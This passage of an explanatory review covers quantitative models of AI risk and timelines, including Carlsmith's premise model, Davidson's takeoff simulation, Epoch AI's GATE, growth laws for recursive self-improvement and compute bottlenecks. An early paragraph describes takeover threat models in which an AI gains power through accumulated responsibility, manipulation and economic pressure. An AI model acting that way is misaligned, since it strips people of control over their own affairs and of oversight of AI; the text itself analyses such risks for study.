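The opposing view is that humanity has never dealt with a major danger by meeting a full list of conditions in advance. People respond to accidents, pass laws, abandon products and improvise, and a model that requires a complete plan for survival leaves these responses out. Which view is better depends mostly on how fast AI improves and whether early failures are visible and small enough to learn from.

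The choice of framing also determines whether uncertainty appears to raise or lower the risk. The researchers who built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model progressively widened the distribution around his value for each premise. The median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changed. If the model instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, the same widening lowers the median chance of survival, so ignorance seems to make the world more dangerous. Neither shift affects the overall probability, which is given by the mean. The researchers concluded that the framing is itself uncertain and suggested running both kinds of model side by side.

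Neither framing accounts for routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound. The difference can be large. One reviewer's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but that reviewer put the overall risk at 65 percent. Participants in a workshop on the interactive version found a gap at premise 4. An AI could gain power by legal means, as people handed it more and more responsibility, or it could take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. In either case, humanity might lose control without first suffering a trillion dollars of damage.

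## Models that turn computing power into automation

Carlsmith entered the chance that advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070 as a single number. Other researchers have tried to calculate the date from the money, chips and research that go into AI. In an influential 2020 attempt at Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI with that year's algorithms, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford it if chips and algorithms kept improving and budgets kept growing. Her median estimate was about 2050.

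Steady improvement is a doubtful assumption if AI attracts more money as it gets better and also does some of the research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates both effects with the Full Takeoff Model. The model estimates when full automation will arrive and how long "takeoff" will last. Takeoff is the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year, so takeoff is defined by what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it.

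### From investment to automation and back

The model's central quantity is the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles, just as it would with twice as many chips.

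At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP is enough for 20 percent of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all of them. The simulation also checks whether there are enough chips to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks now, but chip supply is rarely a constraint.

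Once AI takes over a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Running far more AI workers than there were people raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the total. Davidson's best guess is an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about two-thirds, which means that plenty of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. At that elasticity, the largest possible factor is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth by between 1.25 and about 2.

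The same rule applies to research on chips and algorithms. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research had produced about five doublings of operations per dollar, while the same increase for software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He also assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which makes investment jump. Better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets increase the effective compute of the next training run, and the cycle repeats.

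This feedback makes takeoff much faster in the model. With Davidson's best guesses and human investment alone, takeoff lasts about 12 years. Letting AI do part of the work cuts that to about 5. When Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges, the median was about 3 years, and the middle 80 percent of runs lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

### The training requirement and the FLOP gap

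Two parameters determine how hard it is to reach full automation. The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson took its distribution from Cotra's work, with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 billion times the largest training run at the time. The FLOP gap is the ratio between that requirement and the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of those tasks. His best guess was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

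Nobody has measured either number. To estimate the gap, Davidson noted that a 10 percent bigger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", he estimated that a brain ten times bigger would add about 120 points, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger might take 100 times the compute to train, so by this argument the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

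Progress in language models suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with some 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size. The gap could be larger still if some jobs require training on tasks that last months, while a fifth of jobs require training only on short ones. These arguments limit the range, but the choice of four orders of magnitude is a judgement.

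### Which parameters came out on top

To rank the parameters, Davidson moved each one from a conservative value (slower takeoff) to an aggressive value (faster takeoff) while holding the others fixed. He listed the most important for the length of takeoff, in order:

1. The training requirement.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, since doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress.
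4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How badly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold research back.
7. How far an AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

In other runs, Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. In a simpler calculation without AI automation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, while crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two or three years.

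The requirement limits the size of the gap, because the gap can't be larger than the whole distance from today's AI to full automation. If the requirement is low, companies will also reach the gap while their largest training runs still use a small fraction of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it by using more chips.

The ranking came from moving one parameter at a time, a method whose weaknesses the invented model showed. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI and programmed the simulation, calls the exercise "a superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The 10,000 runs, by contrast, varied all the parameters together, and Davidson gave the requirement and the gap a moderate correlation. He also redrew combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This step alone lowered the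 median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

### Why a smaller gap can delay full automation

In the Full Takeoff Model, a smaller gap delays full automation if the training requirement stays the same, although one might expect the opposite. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do a fifth of tasks at 10³² FLOP. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, it can't do so until 10³⁴. Useful AI then arrives later, so investors respond later and AI starts helping with research later. Progress from there to full automation is faster, but not by enough to make up for the later start. In Davidson's experiments, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

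The result depends on which quantity stays fixed. The table lists the thresholds for three cases as powers of ten, calculated with the formulas in the model's code.

| Case | All tasks | Gap | 20% of tasks | 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 36 | 4 | 32 | 30.6 |
| Smaller gap, same requirement | 36 | 2 | 34 | 33.3 |
| Larger gap, same 20% threshold | 39 | 7 | 32 | 29.5 |

In the third case, someone learns that the hardest jobs are harder to automate than expected but doesn't change their mind about the easiest fifth. A critic who examined the code found that investors in the model then wake up about two and a half years earlier. The table shows that the compute needed for 5 percent of tasks falls about twelvefold, although nobody has learned anything about those tasks. This happens because the code derives the whole curve from the requirement and the gap, so stretching the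 upper part also stretches the lower part. One can defend this by arguing that if tasks are spread out above 20 percent, they are probably spread out below it too, but a user of the model could easily miss that assumption.

The critic also shrank the gap to almost nothing while keeping the 20 percent threshold at 10³². Full automation then came a little over a year earlier, or 3.4 years earlier after the critic rewrote the code to keep the lower part of the curve fixed. A smaller gap therefore delays full automation if the requirement is held fixed and brings it forward if the 20 percent threshold is held fixed, so a single bar on a tornado chart could not represent both effects.

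Davidson drew the general lesson that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This holds in the model when only the gap changes, but whatever slows takeoff in reality may change other inputs too. For example, if AI has trouble with the harder tasks, the work left to people may also hold research back more. The critic kept the requirement unchanged but entered a wider gap, worse bottlenecks and no option to substitute longer thinking for training. The result was a slower takeoff and a later arrival.

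### GATE and its investing planner

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, with one rate before the awakening and another after it. In *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, Epoch AI made investment a choice within the model. One part of the model turns spending into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third combines human work, AI work and ordinary capital to produce economic output. An imaginary planner then divides that output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI.

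The planner chooses the path that maximises the welfare of a typical household over all future time:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth, β is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Spending on AI lowers consumption now and raises it later, so a lower β favours more investment. The date of automation in GATE therefore depends on value parameters as well as empirical ones.

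By default the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task, so it invests without waiting for evidence. An optional setting replaces this certainty with probabilities. In one example, investors start with a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than half of tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that it can do everything. When AI passes the halfway mark, they divide the rejected 50 percent equally between the other two possibilities, raising them to 55 and 45 percent. This setting slows investment and growth. Users can also switch off the assumption that displaced workers move smoothly into other tasks, or reduce the incentive to invest in research.

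GATE has dozens of parameters, and Epoch AI's documentation gives a source for each. A selection of these parameters shows how much the quality of the evidence varies.

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Cotra's biological comparisons |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from the largest run in 2025 | 55% | 40% to 80% | Judgement from studies of automation |
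| Returns to chip research | 5.2 | not listed here | Davidson's estimate from data on chips, 2006 to 2022 |
| Steepness of the cost of adding chips quickly | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement |
| Time needed to expand chip production | 2 years | 1 to 4 | 635 factory projects, 1990 to 2020 |
| Yearly loss of chips to failure | 30% | not listed here | 18,688 processors in one supercomputer |

The data are best for factories and failing chips. The requirement and the gap, which Davidson ranked highest, still rest on analogy and judgement, but defining the gap as a share of the remaining distance removes one oddity. The default share equals just under six orders of magnitude, and raising the requirement delays both the start of substantial automation and the end.

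Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It considers GATE more useful for the broad shape of events than for specific numbers, and notes that the search for the best investment path can fail under some settings.

### What GATE leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing the paper. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how GATE models the flow of money from automation into new chip factories, but thought it came close to "ignoring superhuman performance" on the most important questions. He wanted to know how AI systems become better researchers with more training, and whether very capable systems could build factories much faster or bypass the existing supply chain.

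The equation for software progress supports his complaint. Written out, it is

growth in software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is the efficiency already reached, I is the money spent on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. More capable AI makes the economy richer, which can raise I, but nothing in the equation makes a dollar of research go further because the researchers are now better than any human. In Davidson's model, AI does take over research tasks directly. Greenblatt also asked how returns to software research decline near the limits of efficiency. GATE does include a term for that, which shrinks growth steadily to zero, though the shape of the decline is an assumption.

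He also objected that the model did not separately account for compute spent on research experiments, which he believed used more than training or running AI for useful work. That share is measurable, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute.

Greenblatt could not tell which of GATE's many details mattered. He asked, for example, whether including the compute used to run AI affected the results. The most aggressive preset on the website, labelled the 95th percentile, gave a slower takeoff than his own median, and he suspected that no settings would match it. If so, he and Epoch disagree about the model's structure, and no study of its parameters could settle the disagreement.

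GATE has several limitations, which are described in its paper. The model has no separate input for data, represents all algorithmic progress as one number, assumes a fixed list of tasks although automation may create new ones, and leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

### How the forecasts have fared

At publication, Davidson's best guesses put full automation in 2044, or about 2040 once the model allowed AI to make up for less training with longer thinking. By early 2025, training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute was therefore growing roughly twelvefold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth implied by the model's original settings.

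One update of the model tested two changes separately and together. Faster growth rates moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, a new estimate of what AI could already do moved it to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The growth rates came from measured trends, but the new estimate, which had the larger effect, depended on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. That guess lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The update's most aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, but it has not happened as the year ends.

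In December 2025, forecasters who had built a newer model that extrapolates AI's performance on benchmarks also reported that Davidson's older model gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it included the faster growth in compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings gave 2034.

Davidson had warned about one of these errors. Most measurements available to him showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years for the training of general AI. He noted that a shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by two to five years. Readers could not have learned this from his published ranking, which concerned the length of takeoff rather than the date.

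### How much comes from chips and how much from algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Its statistical method, explained in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, places many benchmarks on one difficulty scale, so a single score can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks.

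An experiment points to a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with every combination of the public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

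| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption (2023) | 1.3 | 4 |
| Patel and Han's experiment | 1.9 | 24 |
| Trend used in the 2025 update | 3 | 243 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 7,776 |

The estimates differ in what they measure. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than leading systems use, and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some improvements may help only at larger scale, and others belong to later stages of training. Their result still matters for both simulations because most of the gain came from data, which neither simulation includes as a separate input.

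Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what AI models can do. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high.

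Such errors distort estimates of how much progress came from chips and how much from algorithms, because researchers usually attribute to algorithms the growth in effective compute that physical compute doesn't account for. If effective compute has risen 1,000-fold and outsiders believe physical compute rose 100-fold, they will credit algorithms with the remaining factor of 10. If physical compute actually rose only 10-fold, the correct factor for algorithms is 100.

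Kaplan's data also raise doubts about whether a single measure of effective compute is enough. He compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, and by an index of capability. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and takes place after the stage of training that pretraining loss measures.

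The split matters most for predicting what happens when one source of growth slows. If most progress comes from algorithms, a shortage of chips or money would delay automation less than Davidson's original settings imply. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new algorithms. A shortage of chips could therefore also slow algorithmic progress, and researchers could not tell by how much from each source's past share of growth.

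## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

If chips ran short, AI companies could still look for software that gets more out of the chips they have, and AI systems could do much of that work. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress can slow down even if AI does all the research.

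### The growth law and its threshold

Economists describe this with a growth law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. GATE's equation for software progress is one version of it. With research effort E in place of money, the law is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E^λ

where S is again software efficiency. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The parameter λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate some of one another's work.

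Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate then varies as

S^(−β) × S^λ = S^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, with the threshold at r = 1.

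If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, efficiency in the model would become infinite in less than four years. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

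The table gives times as multiples of the first doubling, with β = 1 throughout.

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.6 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 | no limit |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 12 | 85 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 1,715 | no limit |

These values keep the arithmetic simple, although λ is normally at most 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ − β determines how sharply.

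Near the threshold, a small error in r can reverse the forecast. An estimate of 1.05 predicts an explosion, but if the true value is 0.95, progress will slow down. Software can't become infinitely efficient, however, so how much the error matters in practice depends on how much room for improvement there is. If physical limits allow ten more doublings of efficiency (about a thousandfold gain), reaching them takes only about a third longer at 0.95 than at 1.05. If they allow forty doublings, it takes almost four times as long.

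The distance to those limits is therefore also an important parameter, but it is poorly known. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated it for their simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. In a later discussion, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than their range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

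Some parts of the software will reach their limits before others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50 percent of maximum efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient. AI may also be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stalls until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

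### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all AI research, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did it. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must have exactly offset the growing effort. That means β times the growth rate of S equalled λ times the growth rate of E, so

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

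Davidson estimated this ratio for the Full Takeoff Model, finding that efficiency doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate. On its central figures, each year AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives r = 1.07.

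Other researchers have used kinds of software with longer records. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers a chess engine, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older fields: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a list of constraints. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in work for the research organisation Forethought, compared doubling times across several fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, covers language models and vision.

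| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | not listed here | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | not listed here | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | not listed here | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | not listed here | 0.25 to 3.10 |
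| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not listed here | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. The method is also biased, because fast progress attracts money and staff, so some of the growth in effort may be a result of progress instead of its cause. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this, and they considered even their chess result, which rests on the best data, only weak evidence that effort drives progress. They also found that dividing one growth rate by the other probably greatly overstates the returns for chess. If the same is true of language models,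 Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is too high.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ, and the one a forecaster chooses largely determines r. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the 1.9-fold annual gain from Patel and Han's experiment gives r = 0.75, a threefold gain gives 1.3, and the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated gives 2.1.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues include the chips used for experiments, and weight each input's growth by its share of spending. Staff and experimental chips both grew roughly threefold a year, as did efficiency on the estimate they use, so their r is 1. With threefold growth in effort instead of 2.4-fold, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. Effort may now be growing even faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for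 internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

### While people still do part of the research

The threshold r = 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, replaces it with two conditions that must both hold. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough (the efficiency returns of 1.07), and it has to take over human research tasks fast enough (the capability returns). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

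No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

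Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 percent of the draws, the capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs were drawn from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

Of the simulation's six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion happens. Learning that rate would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

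That ranking depends on how Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress. Three of them lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth is 0.09. It comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations, and found that nearly all the gain since 2012 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The gain that did not depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold in eleven years. This estimate is far below 0.42, the bottom of the range in Tadepalli's list of inputs, and using it alone would put r at about 0.1. It matters here because the question is what happens when the supply of chips stops growing.

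Tadepalli also argues that a regulator could rule out an explosion in the model by holding the efficiency returns at or below 1, which would mean lowering them about 6 percent from the central estimate. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction needed could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

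- the returns to research effort, about 1
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points gained when the logarithm of software efficiency rises by one unit, about 6.5

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each point to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6.

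They call this a rough calculation, and the 9 percent is its weakest part. In one METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. People can misjudge their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't increase research effort proportionally. But the reported gains are rising, so a product below 1 in 2026 doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon after.

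### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments, yet even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might have to wait for chips before testing their ideas. Its ranking of inputs by share of variance therefore isn't evidence that efficiency matters more than experiments.

How much they would have to wait depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ). σ is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per car.

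Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

E = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). They hold K fixed and let AI labour grow with software efficiency. In the notation used above, the condition for explosive growth is then:

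| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. When σ equals 1, the condition becomes γr > 1, where γ is labour's weight. In the example with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a γ of 0.5 makes γr equal to 0.6, so the explosion dies out. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

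Even if σ is below 1, research can speed up a lot before compute limits it. When ρ is negative, the term with L vanishes as L becomes unlimited, and research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ) × K. If compute and labour start with equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when σ is 0.83 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gets about 30 for the middle case. A thirtyfold speed-up would compress a year of software progress into twelve days for as long as it lasted, so how far σ is below 1 may matter as much as whether it is below 1 at all.

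Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

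The second version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that a single experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. The companies did not respond by shifting towards labour, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research uses labour and computing in fixed proportions. The same data therefore make an explosion plausible or nearly rule it out, depending on whether useful experiments are assumed to need near-frontier scale.

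Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A different ratio would not affect the estimates of σ as long as it was constant, because the statistical method absorbs any constant ratio. But if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

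Another dispute is whether better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If it does, doubling efficiency doubles both the AI researchers and the experiments they can run. Research effort then rises in proportion to S whatever the value of σ, and the test is again whether λ exceeds β. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better software doesn't have this effect, because it also makes the largest models more capable, and an experiment that has to match those models needs as many chips as before. On this view, the main question is how well researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full scale, and whether AI gets better at doing so.

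Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest how companies could improve it. The most informative study would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, but it would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

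### Research taste

If experiments are scarce, it helps to choose them well. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, centres its test for an explosion on this skill. In its model, research effort is the rate at which a company can run experiments multiplied by its "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group treats compute and coding labour as mild complements, with σ at about 0.87, so faster coding eventually stops helping. It estimates that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by between 2-fold and about 200-fold, with 90 percent confidence.

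Taste has no such bottleneck in the model. Suppose the rate of experiments and training compute are both fixed, and taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. The growth rate of software efficiency then varies as S^(m − β), so better taste alone accelerates progress if m is greater than β. This is the earlier condition with m in place of λ. Under one author's inputs, 38 percent of simulations met it.

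The group quantifies taste by assuming that the best researcher in a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, and doubling it takes about 1.6 standard deviations. If β were 1, an AI's taste would have to improve by at least that much each time effective compute doubled. The same formula applies to AI systems with better taste than any human. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, although nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but the evidence for how taste varies among human researchers is a survey of twelve people.

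The 38 percent and Tadepalli's 49 percent can't be averaged because they come from different tests, and AI research could pass either one and fail the other. Tadepalli counts AI that outdoes the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency on a task, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. The taste-only test leaves out the growing number of AI researchers.

The taste-only condition also assumes that an AI gains taste by becoming more capable. Human researchers acquire much of their taste by running experiments, and what they learn goes out of date as the field changes. If the same is true of AI, a shortage of chips would also slow the improvement of taste, and m would fall when it was most needed.

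Direct evidence on AI's research taste is limited and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas, and a 2026 study that found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. In 2026 Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The ratings for tasks that involve choosing experiments would be direct evidence of how fast taste is improving, but Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals.

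## The AI Futures Model and a simpler version of it

Research taste is one component of the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model's first major output is an arrival date for the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based that date on METR's measurements of time horizon. Within eight months it was relying mostly on other evidence, because nobody could settle how the time horizon trend would continue.

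### From time horizons to a date

The simplest way to forecast the Automated Coder is to extend METR's trend until AI can complete tasks of some chosen length. This assumes that the trend depends only on the calendar. But the supply of chips or money could slow down, AI could speed up its own development, and later doublings of the horizon could be easier or harder than earlier ones. The AI Futures Model allows for all of these in four steps:

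1. The simulation estimates how fast effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. This converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
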